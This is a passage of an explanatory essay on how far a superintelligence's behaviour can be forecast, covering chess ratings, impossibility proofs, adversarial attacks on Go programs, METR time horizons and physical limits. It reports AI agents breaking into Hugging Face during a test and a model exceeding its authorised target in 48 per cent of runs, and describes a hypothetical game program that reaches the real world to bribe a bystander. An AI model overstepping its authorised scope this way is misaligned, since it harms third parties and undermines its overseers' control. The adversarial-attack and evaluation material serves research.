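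Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one particular system may resist explanation. ChatGPT might produce the same behaviour through machinery in a thousand different places, and scientists might still find it hard to understand after decades of work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a burning log. Perhaps no one will ever be able to say which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float west, but people know what fire is and why it burns, and they can light it and put it out.

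This is a strong argument for expecting a science of intelligence, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the record of science is less one-sided than it looks, because a solved mystery counts as a success, while one that humans could never solve would stay open, as the problem of consciousness has. The second is that human intelligence is only one kind. The regularity from handaxes to reactors shows that brains like ours work by general principles, but a superintelligence might also use others we haven't discovered. The earlier successes of science give some reason to think we could learn these too.

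How useful such a science would be depends on what someone wants to know. A firefighter can work from a forecast of where the fire will spread, but a man with a thatched roof also needs to know where individual embers will land. Similarly, a general theory of intelligence might help people predict what a superintelligence was likely to be good at and build one with more reliable aims, without explaining why it had just made a particular request. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people are nowhere near having such a theory, and they warn that a superintelligence could kill everyone whether or not anyone could have understood it.

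### What becomes of the species-gap argument

If the universality claim is true, the premise that nothing marks humans as the top of the series is false for comprehension. Other minds may be faster and better informed than ours, but none would surpass our comprehension the way ours surpasses that of chimpanzees, so the analogy fails. Its conclusion becomes easier to defend, however. People could reason about greater minds because both would have the ability to form and test explanations, and people could learn any concept they lacked. Hanson and Vinding both reject the comparison with animals and, for that reason, expect people to know more about superintelligence.

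If McGinn and Fodor are right, the analogy holds, and Vinge can use it as well as his opponents can. We might understand a far more capable mind no better than a cat understands us. Defenders of the species-gap argument would then have to rely on what a less capable mind can know without understanding, such as when its owner will come home. They should also expect surprises like the sale of the forest.

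The universality claim seems to be best supported for carrying out computations and least supported for understanding them. For understanding, the evidence is mostly that humans have kept finding new concepts when they needed them. This is encouraging, but it covers only problems that humans have solved. The evidence for closure, the view that some things are permanently beyond human understanding, is that every other animal we know of has such limits. However, nobody can produce an example of something humans could never understand.

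Forecasters can do a lot without settling this question. If a client would need 500 years to follow his tax return, learning that he could follow it in principle helps him very little, because he has to decide this year whether to sign it. He will decide better by looking at how his accountant's earlier returns turned out and what she stands to gain from this one.

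## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

A client who has seen how his accountant's earlier returns turned out can forecast this year's tax bill without knowing how she will arrive at it. Similarly, a casual chess player facing the world champion is almost certain that she will win, even though he doesn't know where she will move next. If he always knew, he could play as well as she does by making the moves he expected from her.

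Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a more capable agent's next action but more sure of the result it will bring about. Although the term is named after Vinge, this confidence about results contradicts his strongest claim, that a superhuman world would be "completely unknowable".

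A person can be surer of a result than of the moves that produce it. Suppose the casual player thinks the champion will choose move A, B or C, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. By his own judgment of the positions, her side has a 50 per cent chance of winning after A, 40 per cent after B and 10 per cent after C. If a machine that picked moves at random using his probabilities took her place, he should give its side a chance of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.43, or 43 per cent. He would give the champion 99 per cent, even though he assigns the same probabilities to her next move as to the machine's.

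If the machine surprises him by playing C, he thinks it has blundered, but if the champion does, he suspects that C is a much better move than he realised. He trusts her choice over his own opinion of the position, so he can predict the result without working out where each move leads.

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict a chess computer's move by working through all its calculations on paper. But that would take far too long, and the rule applies to people who have to make their prediction unaided and in time to use it. The rule also allows some moves to be predictable. If an opponent takes the champion's queen and the champion can safely recapture, even a beginner can guess that she will.

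### From a rating gap to a forecast

Elo ratings let chess players say how sure they should be. If an opponent's rating is *D* points higher than a player's own, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1/11, or 0.091 | about 9 points in 100 games |
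| 800 | 1/101, or 0.0099 | about 1 point in 100 games |
| 1,600 | 1/10,001, or 0.0001 | about 1 point in 10,000 games |

Every further 400 points in the rating gap between two chess players multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A beginner rated 300 should score one point against Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 2.9 million games.

Nobody will ever play those games, and the formula is much better tested for small rating gaps than for large ones because tournament players mostly meet opponents of roughly their own strength. The statistician Jeff Sonas compared the formula with real results and found that weaker players did somewhat better than it predicted. The international chess federation has long treated most gaps of more than 400 points as 400 points when it updates ratings.

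Ratings far above the human range come from chains of comparisons. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used such a chain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* to rate KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. They started from another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 games against four leading professionals. They then estimated how much stronger or weaker various versions of KataGo were than ELF OpenGo, and rated KataGo at about 4,500 on a fairly modest setting. The best human player was rated 3,845.

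Twenty wins out of twenty leaves the size of the rating gap uncertain. A program that wins only 83 per cent of its games, which corresponds to a gap of about 280 points, will win twenty in a row about once in forty attempts. Wang and colleagues assumed a win rate of at least 90 per cent, or about 400 points, and admitted that the record didn't entirely justify this. They also had to assume that rating gaps add up along the chain, so that if one player is 400 points better than a second, and the second is 400 better than a third, the first will beat the third as often as an 800-point favourite should.

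### Leaving the board

The casual player's forecast also depends on knowing that the champion wants to win. A grandmaster playing his six-year-old daughter may be trying to lose convincingly, and his skill then makes it more likely that he will. Finding out an AI system's goal is a problem in itself. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people can't solve it without already being able to predict the system's behaviour.

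The player also needs some measure of the champion's strength, which he gets from her record against other people. If he had only seen her beat beginners, he would know that she was better than a beginner but not by how much. Finally, he relies on the rules, which allow only a win, a loss or a draw and forbid her to do anything except move her pieces. He can therefore be sure that if she beats him, he will lose nothing more than the game.

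In noughts and crosses, the rules are so restrictive that strength hardly matters. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, and many children learn how never to lose, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat them. Chess, by contrast, is a rich domain, meaning one too large or too poorly known for us to list the best strategies.

In a rich domain an agent may be "cognitively uncontainable", meaning people can't think of all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also describes a strong form, in which the agent relies on facts people don't know, so they couldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would have understood a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics that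 makes it work.

An agent that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them like this by searching among strategies that they find hard to think about.

Arbital also imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that switches its own transistors to make a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The child was guaranteed a draw only if the program could do nothing but fill in squares. Every game takes place in the real world, and a sufficiently capable player may find a way to act there.

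An opponent that can act outside the game is more likely to achieve its goal, so a forecaster who knows that goal can be even more confident that it will succeed. But he can predict much less about what else will happen. Who wins is nearly all that matters about the result of a chess game, whereas a prediction that a machine will cure a disease leaves out what it will do to the patients, the hospital's money and anyone who tries to switch it off. Those effects may matter more to people than whether the machine achieves its goal.

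AI systems have already done this on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then designed an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. These are the company's own figures from a single evaluation, and a model that stays within its authorised target in one test might not do so in another.

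### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to prove that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will decide. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
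4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof depends on its third step, which repeats the argument about the chess champion. That step works only if the person can predict every decision exactly, by thinking it through. A patient can correctly predict that the surgeon will wash her hands without becoming a surgeon, and someone who can predict all of a superintelligence's moves at noughts and crosses is its equal only at that game. The prediction must also come from reasoning, because a person could predict the machine by running an identical copy on the same input a few minutes earlier, which takes no intelligence.

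Yampolskiy accepts most of these limits. He uses "unpredictability" to mean only that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict specific actions, and he says they may still use statistics to do better than random guessing. He also grants, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. So the proof rules out an exact forecast of everything a superintelligence will do, which few people have claimed to offer.

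He still concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from the proof, because people can sometimes rule out an action without knowing which action the machine will choose. A programmer can't predict her chess program's next move, but she may be able to prove that it will never move a bishop along a row. Defining "never harm anyone" precisely and proving that a machine will obey it is far harder, but that difficulty comes from the definition and the size of the real world, and the proof of unpredictability doesn't deal with either.

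Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people's surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. In chess, though, the surprise from each move can't keep growing. A person who has no idea which of 20 legal moves a player will choose gets log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of surprise from the move, however strong the player is. The final result becomes less surprising as the gap widens.

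In a different argument, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that no fairly simple procedure can predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system will do harm. If one existed, the system could run it on itself and learn what it was going to decide before it had weighed the reasons. They think no mind can do this, because the decision depends on the weighing.

They admit that their main premise is an intuition and that their argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions. For example, a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it. They still worry that, with so much at stake, a probabilistic forecast of safety is good enough only if someone can prove how large its error might be, and they know of no way to do that for very intelligent systems.

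### Contrary sequences and dull programs

Mathematicians have exact results about the limits of prediction, and people sometimes cite them as though they were about intelligence. Shane Legg proved one in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor sees the digits so far and guesses the next one. It "learns to predict" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

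Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. This is because, for any predictor *p*, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit is the opposite of what *p* predicts. If *p* predicts that the first digit will be 0, the first digit is 1, and so on. The program that generates this sequence consists only of *p* and a short instruction to reverse its predictions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than *p*. Every simple predictor therefore gets every digit of some simple sequence wrong.

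Assigning probabilities doesn't help, because the next digit can always be the one the predictor thinks less likely. This matters for forecasts about a mind that knows how people forecast and wants to surprise them. Such a mind doesn't have to be more intelligent than they are in any other way. A toddler can surprise his parents by doing the opposite of what they expect, as long as he knows what that is.

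The theorem is about methods that work on every sequence up to some level of complexity, and people don't need such a general method to forecast a particular mind. Legg shows that a simple predictor can learn some enormously complex sequences. For example, a million random digits followed by only 0s make a very complex sequence, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will get every digit after the first million right.

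He also shows that one fixed, simple predictor can eventually learn any sequence whose *n*th digit some program can compute in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. That probably includes anything a real machine would do. The predictor runs every program of up to *n* digits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and bases its prediction on the first one that fits the sequence so far. Predicting the hundredth digit or so would take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, so nobody could use the predictor. The practical obstacle to predicting a real machine is therefore the amount of computing required, which a theorem that assumes unlimited time can't measure.

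Rice's theorem rules out any method for always correctly deciding whether an arbitrary program has a particular behaviour, such as ever printing the word "hello". The only exceptions are behaviours that all programs have or that none do. Suppose we had a perfect test for printing "hello". We could take any program and make a new one that runs it silently and then prints "hello". Testing the new program would tell us whether the original ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always decide that.

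Even a simple program can defeat such a test. A few lines of code can check the even numbers from 4 upward and print "hello" on finding one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have tried since 1742 to find out whether such a number exists, without success, so nobody knows whether this program will ever print anything.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning proves that no general method can decide whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. Engineers do this by writing programs they can check and rejecting any they can't. Rice's theorem would apply to a superintelligence's program only in the way it applies to a calculator's. It rules out a test that works on all programs, but someone might still be able to prove something about a particular program.

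### The ring of stones

Forecasts based on strength can also fail in games with simple rules, a known goal and accurate measurements. By 2022 most Go players would have been certain that KataGo would beat any amateur. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could see how KataGo would respond to any position but not the inner workings of its network.

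The first adversary tricked a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead into ending the game too early. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games, though its training took only 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule against ending the game early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the corrected KataGo, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chances usually stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often fell sharply just one move before the capture.

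Giving KataGo more time helped only a little:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million positions, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a very good home computer.

The adversary was a terrible Go player. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, reports that Tony Wang, a team member and a novice at Go, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. Elo ratings can't describe these results. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3 per cent score against KataGo would make it about 620 points stronger than KataGo, with a rating above 5,100, and a novice would have practically no chance of beating it. The formula assumes that rating differences add up along a chain of players, which fails here because the adversary beat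 KataGo, KataGo would beat Wang, and Wang beat the adversary.

People could use the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He was one level below the top amateur rank, according to VICE's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Others have since beaten several leading programs in the same way.

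KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from positions in which the trick was already under way. The old adversary soon lost nearly every game. But Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired version, and the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move.

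Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair after much more practice, and two others. Against a KataGo network from May 2024, a newly trained adversary won 56 per cent of games by capturing bigger rings, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo then learned to defend. The last adversary still won 42 per cent of games at the same setting. To test whether the kind of neural network was to blame, they built a Go program on a different kind, and it lost 78 per cent of its games to a version of the same attack.

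The repairs did make attacks require more computing power, and each worked well against the attacks KataGo had already faced. But the program didn't learn the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured, which a human beginner can pick up in a few minutes. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that learns by playing against itself may never face such strange moves.

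KataGo still beats people who play normal Go, so the forecast that it will win is right nearly all the time. But a rating summarizes results against the opponents a player has met, and it can't be used to predict the result against an opponent who has spent a million games looking for a weakness. Even extreme capability wouldn't show that a superintelligence had no foolish weaknesses.

They would also be wrong to count on finding one. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo that never tried to stop it, and a superintelligence might not give anyone that opportunity.

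### When the tasks run out

AI systems outside games have no tournament ratings. The best-known substitute comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. It gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* explains that METR finds this length by fitting a logistic curve to the success rates. The Elo formula uses the same S-shaped curve, with the opponent's rating in place of task length.

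METR can fit the curve well only if a model passes some tasks and fails others. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes what happened when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Like ELF OpenGo after its twenty wins, the model was clearly strong, but METR couldn't say how strong. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The problem shows in METR's data as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives them for October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

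| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, as *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes, but by May it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model had reached the top of the scale only because METR asked for 50 per cent success, and that there was plenty of room left at 80 per cent and more at 95. The table partly supports him. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon doubled while the 80 per cent horizon rose by only four minutes, but the intervals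 are so wide that neither change is certain.

Other critics doubt the scale itself. Witkin complains that METR timed too few people and that its tasks are unrealistic, since a computer can mark them all and none involves dealing with other agents. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extending the line on METR's chart is riskier than it looks because a tenfold increase has no fixed meaning, whereas 400 Elo points should mean the same odds anywhere on the scale.

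METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post whose full title ends with "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

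Longer tasks will postpone the problem, but measuring how long people take to do them is more expensive. METR can pay several programmers to spend a day on a task, but few organisations could pay several to spend a year on one, so somebody has to estimate how long it would take. Open-ended tasks need human markers, who may not recognise when work is better than their own. A scale based on human performance becomes less reliable as models approach its top, and a superintelligence would by definition be beyond it.

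### Forecasts that came true too early

AI systems have often reached a given score sooner than people predicted. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records about future AI. The experts gave AI about a 9 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the forecasters gave it about 2 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

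A more recent forecast failed faster. Researchers who measure the length of tasks that AI can do without first writing out its reasoning used data up to April 2026 to predict that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that a model released in September 2026 was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the researchers had run out of hard tasks. The model scored 98 per cent or more on 10 of their 37 benchmarks, and they had to add 10 imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks to fit a curve.

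Ramez Naam thinks that people who rely on such tests make the opposite mistake about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found that it managed far shorter tasks than METR's chart suggested. The length of task that AI could handle with 80 per cent success inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had predicted by extending that chart. Naam had little data from Anthropic, and a few months is a short time for judging a trend.

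Both kinds of error may be real. A test comes with a goal and a way of marking the answer, as a game of chess does. People who expected AI to improve at such tasks were right, but it improved faster than they expected. In much real work, someone has to decide what to aim for and then judge whether the result is good. Success at tests has been a poor guide to how well AI does this kind of work.

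## Predicting from goals and from the limits of physics and computation

Chess ratings and time horizons summarise past performance, so they can't be calculated for a mind that doesn't exist yet. People can still rule out a few things a superintelligence might do, even without knowing how it thinks, because no mind can break the laws of physics or the theorems of mathematics. If they also know what it wants, they can predict some of what it will do.

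### What no mind can do

Michael Nielsen defended this kind of prediction in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay. He took predicting to mean thinking some futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very probable. By this standard, a forecaster who only rules out some futures has still made a prediction, because the others become more likely.

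Nielsen gave the example of special relativity, which implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. No experiment suggests that this is possible, and physicists have several reasons to think it isn't. Someone on Mars who asked a superintelligence on Earth a question would therefore wait at least six minutes for the answer, since light takes about three minutes each way even when the planets are closest. The answer could arrive sooner only if the superintelligence guessed the question and sent its answer early.

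He also described a discovery of 1982, when two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. Leaving out some scale factors, the proof takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose a copier turns a state *a* into two copies, *aa*, and a state *b* into *bb*.
2. Quantum mechanics allows combinations of states, such as *a* + *b*. It also requires that what a device does to a combination is the sum of what it does to the parts. So the copier turns *a* + *b* into *aa* + *bb*.
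3. But two copies of *a* + *b* would be (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *aa* + *ab* + *ba* + *bb*.
4. These results differ, so no device can copy every state.

This proof holds no matter who builds the copier or how clever they are. It uses only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, yet they overlooked the limit for half a century. Nielsen concluded that people can learn a good deal about the limits of future technologies without knowing what those technologies are. The proof still allows a device to copy states that its designer knows in advance and to make imperfect copies of others.

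Mathematics sets limits too. A short set of instructions can describe an enormous network of logic gates, and the "succinct circuit value" problem is to work out the network's output. Three hundred binary digits are enough to number about 2 × 10⁹⁰ gates, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no program on an ordinary computer can solve every case of this problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the description's length. Most researchers believe the same is true of quantum computers, but nobody has proved it, although Nielsen thought that computer scientists had.

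He admitted that limits like these aren't very interesting to someone who wants to know how people will live. He wasn't sure anyone could say much about future social, political or economic institutions, since forecasters do badly even with the present ones.

### A computer powered by the Sun

Ramez Naam had started an argument about such limits the year before, in the email post *Constraints on the "singularity"* (1997). In a follow-up, Naam accepted that superintelligences might be incomprehensible, but thought that people could still use physics to quantify their abilities. He wanted to know, for example, how much computing a given volume of space could hold and how long a mind that started on Earth would take to spread through the galaxy. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reviewed such limits and stressed that they apply to intelligent beings whatever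 their motives, culture or technology.

One of these limits takes only a line of arithmetic. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. A room-temperature computer that used all of it could therefore erase at most

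3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

The limits of physics rule out some feats. Many computers protect data with a secret key of 256 random bits, which can take about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ different values. Suppose trying each key meant erasing even one bit, using the least energy physics allows. A room-temperature computer running on the Sun's entire power output would then need about 3 × 10²² years to try them all, far longer than the roughly 5 billion years the Sun has left. A forecaster can therefore be confident that nobody will read the data by trying every key.

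The data still may not be safe, because the energy limit doesn't stop an attacker from getting round the encryption without solving the mathematical problem behind it. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what theories of computing imply for powerful AI, lists ways America's National Security Agency has done this. Its staff have intercepted computers in the post and added hardware to them, tapped cables, stolen keys and exploited bugs in software.

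The limit also allows far too much computation to imply that a superintelligence would be weak. Within it, the Sun could power about 10³² superintelligences, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second and erasing one bit per operation.

Some of the assumptions behind the calculation are safer than others. A computer at 30 kelvins could erase ten times as many bits with the same energy as one at 300. But the heat a surface radiates depends on the fourth power of its temperature, so the colder computer would need a surface 10,000 times larger to get rid of its heat. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing, so a computer that never discarded information could in principle do more. A quantum computer could search for the key in about 3 × 10³⁸ steps, and energy alone would no longer rule that out. A mind that spread to other stars would have more energy than the Sun alone supplies.

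Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) disputed the proposed physical limits in *Re: Constraints on the "singularity"*, a reply to Naam. He challenged anyone who wanted to put a physical limit on superhuman minds to put it on him first. Naam had asked how much computing fits into a given volume before it collapses into a black hole. Yudkowsky answered that negative matter could bring the total mass to zero, allowing any amount of computing. He suggested that a clever being might use a chaotic physical process to do calculations of any complexity in a fixed time. He also thought that general relativity might let it fill the whole universe instantly.

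Nobody has found negative matter or built anything like the other things proposed. These suggestions show that physical limits depend on assumptions, but a forecaster can allow for that by being 95 or 99 per cent sure instead of certain. Naam replied that he wasn't claiming any limit was unbreakable. Another participant, Dan Clemmensen (1997), raised the more serious objection that the limits depend on our understanding of physics, not the superintelligence's. He didn't worry about new laws of physics until he saw experimental evidence for them, but he noted that a superintelligence might know how to look for them.

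A limit of this kind has failed before. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had almost certainly not lit the Earth for 500 million years, because no energy source he knew of could have kept it burning that long. He added that there might be sources nobody knew about. Nuclear fusion was one, and the Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. Kelvin's arithmetic was sound, and so was the law that energy can't come from nothing, but he assumed that his list of energy sources was complete. Today's forecasters should trust a general law more than a list of ways to exploit it. New physics can also rule out things that once seemed possible, since before 1905 nobody knew of any limit on the speed of a signal.

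Physics also limits how fast a large mind can think, because signals inside it can't travel faster than light. Clark (1997), in *Constraints on the Singularity*, thought this limit hardly mattered. The fastest signals in a human brain travel at about 100 metres a second, and light is 3 million times faster. In the time one of these signals takes to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, light travels 450 kilometres, so a machine the size of a small country could be as well connected as a brain.

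The speed of light would matter a great deal for a computer the size of the Sun, which light takes 4.6 seconds to cross. If the computer's parts thought a million times faster than people do, a message from one side to the other would seem to them to take 54 days, and a reply would take another 54. The parts would therefore have to make most decisions on their own. This fits Vinge's guess that a strongly superhuman mind would be a society of parts, and we can predict this about its organisation without any insight into its thoughts.

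### Hard problems with good answers

People sometimes draw stronger conclusions from the theory of computing than the theorems support. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that programmers have found the shortest route through 85,900 places, although the number of possible routes is more than 386,000 digits long. They have also found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Computer scientists know of no method that always finds the shortest route quickly, and most think there isn't one, but that doesn't mean a superintelligence couldn't solve particular large cases.

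The theorems concern methods that give an exact answer in every case. As *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, someone facing one particular case can use a pattern in it, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem. Human intelligence also depends on rough methods, so a machine wouldn't have to solve hard problems perfectly to outdo us. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Scott Aaronson's point that it would only need better rough methods than the ones we evolved.

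Naam later used the difficulty of problems to argue that AI wouldn't improve itself explosively. Suppose the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and a designer twice as intelligent does twice as much work. If a team of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2, that mind can build one of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The next two will be about 3.4 and 3.7, and no later mind will pass 4.

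This ceiling depends on giving every designer the same time and equipment. If each has four times as much, the ceiling rises to 16. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes this objection in general terms, noting that a powerful agent can usually obtain more computers. Nobody knows whether the difficulty grows with the square, either. The model gives a reason to doubt that intelligence would shoot up to infinity, but a forecaster can't use it to predict where the growth would stop.

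Some limits come from a lack of information. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecast double every two days, extending the forecast by 20 days requires measurements about a thousand times as precise. Extending it by ten years requires measurements about 10⁵⁴⁹ times as precise, which is far finer than the size of an atom allows. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, counts this among the limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. So we can predict that a superintelligence won't know today whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon ten years from now.

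A superintelligence might be able to make it rain even if it couldn't predict when rain would otherwise fall. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped to predict every stable process and control every unstable one. Forecasters who know only what a superintelligence can't predict may be surprised by what it causes, so they also have to ask what it would want to control.

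### What scarcity would teach any mind

Limits may also affect how minds think. In "Communication with Alien Intelligence" (1985), Marvin Minsky argued that people and aliens could probably talk to each other if the aliens wanted to. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it has to economise. To do that, it will need symbols for objects, causes and goals, and some way to compare the resources that different plans require. Minsky also thought that a few ideas, including those of arithmetic, are so much simpler than any alternative that every evolving intelligence will come across them.

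He had some experimental support for this. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had examined the few thousand simplest Turing machines. Some just stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into endless loops. The few that did anything interesting all did the same kind of counting. A search that begins with the simplest procedures will therefore find something like arithmetic early, whoever conducts it.

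This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to understand numbers and costs, but a weaker reason to expect it to share most of our other ideas. The machines were tiny, and a mind with vast resources could use complex ideas. Shared arithmetic might help people talk to such a mind, but they wouldn't learn from it what the mind wanted.

### Predicting from what a mind wants

In 1998, Nick Bostrom thought that the values of superintelligences would largely determine what their world looked like, because their technology would let them shape it as they wished. He also thought people could influence those values, since they would build the first superintelligences. If the builders made no serious mistake, a forecaster would mainly need to know what the builders wanted.

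Bostrom expected only a fairly small number of plausible values for a superintelligence. Each would have its own end state, the arrangement of matter that contained as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence valued. He called this the "track hypothesis", because the world, once started down one of these tracks, would follow it to the end. He didn't think high intelligence would lead a machine to choose nobler aims. He could imagine one whose sole purpose was to turn matter into park benches, though he saw no reason why anyone would build it.

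He also made two predictions that require knowing less about a superintelligence's values. If several independent superintelligences competed, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

The prediction about space partly answers Naam's question about the galaxy. Light takes roughly 75,000 years to travel from Earth to the far side of the galaxy, so by our clocks nothing that starts here can settle all of it sooner than that. That limit follows from physics, but the claim that a superintelligence would expand nearly as fast as it could assumes that it wants something for which more space and matter are useful.

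In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom described three ways to predict a superintelligence's behaviour. If people know what goal its designers intended, and the designers succeeded in giving it that goal, people can predict that it will pursue it. If engineers made it by copying a particular human brain in detail, it may inherit that person's motives, though Bostrom warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. If people know nothing about its origins, they can still ask what would help it achieve almost any goal.

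Predicting from design is hard because companies don't write goals into their most capable AI systems. They train the systems and then test how they behave. Nobody has copied a human brain, so we can't yet predict from inheritance in Bostrom's sense. The remaining method assumes the least and has had the most attention from both supporters and critics.

### Goals that serve other goals

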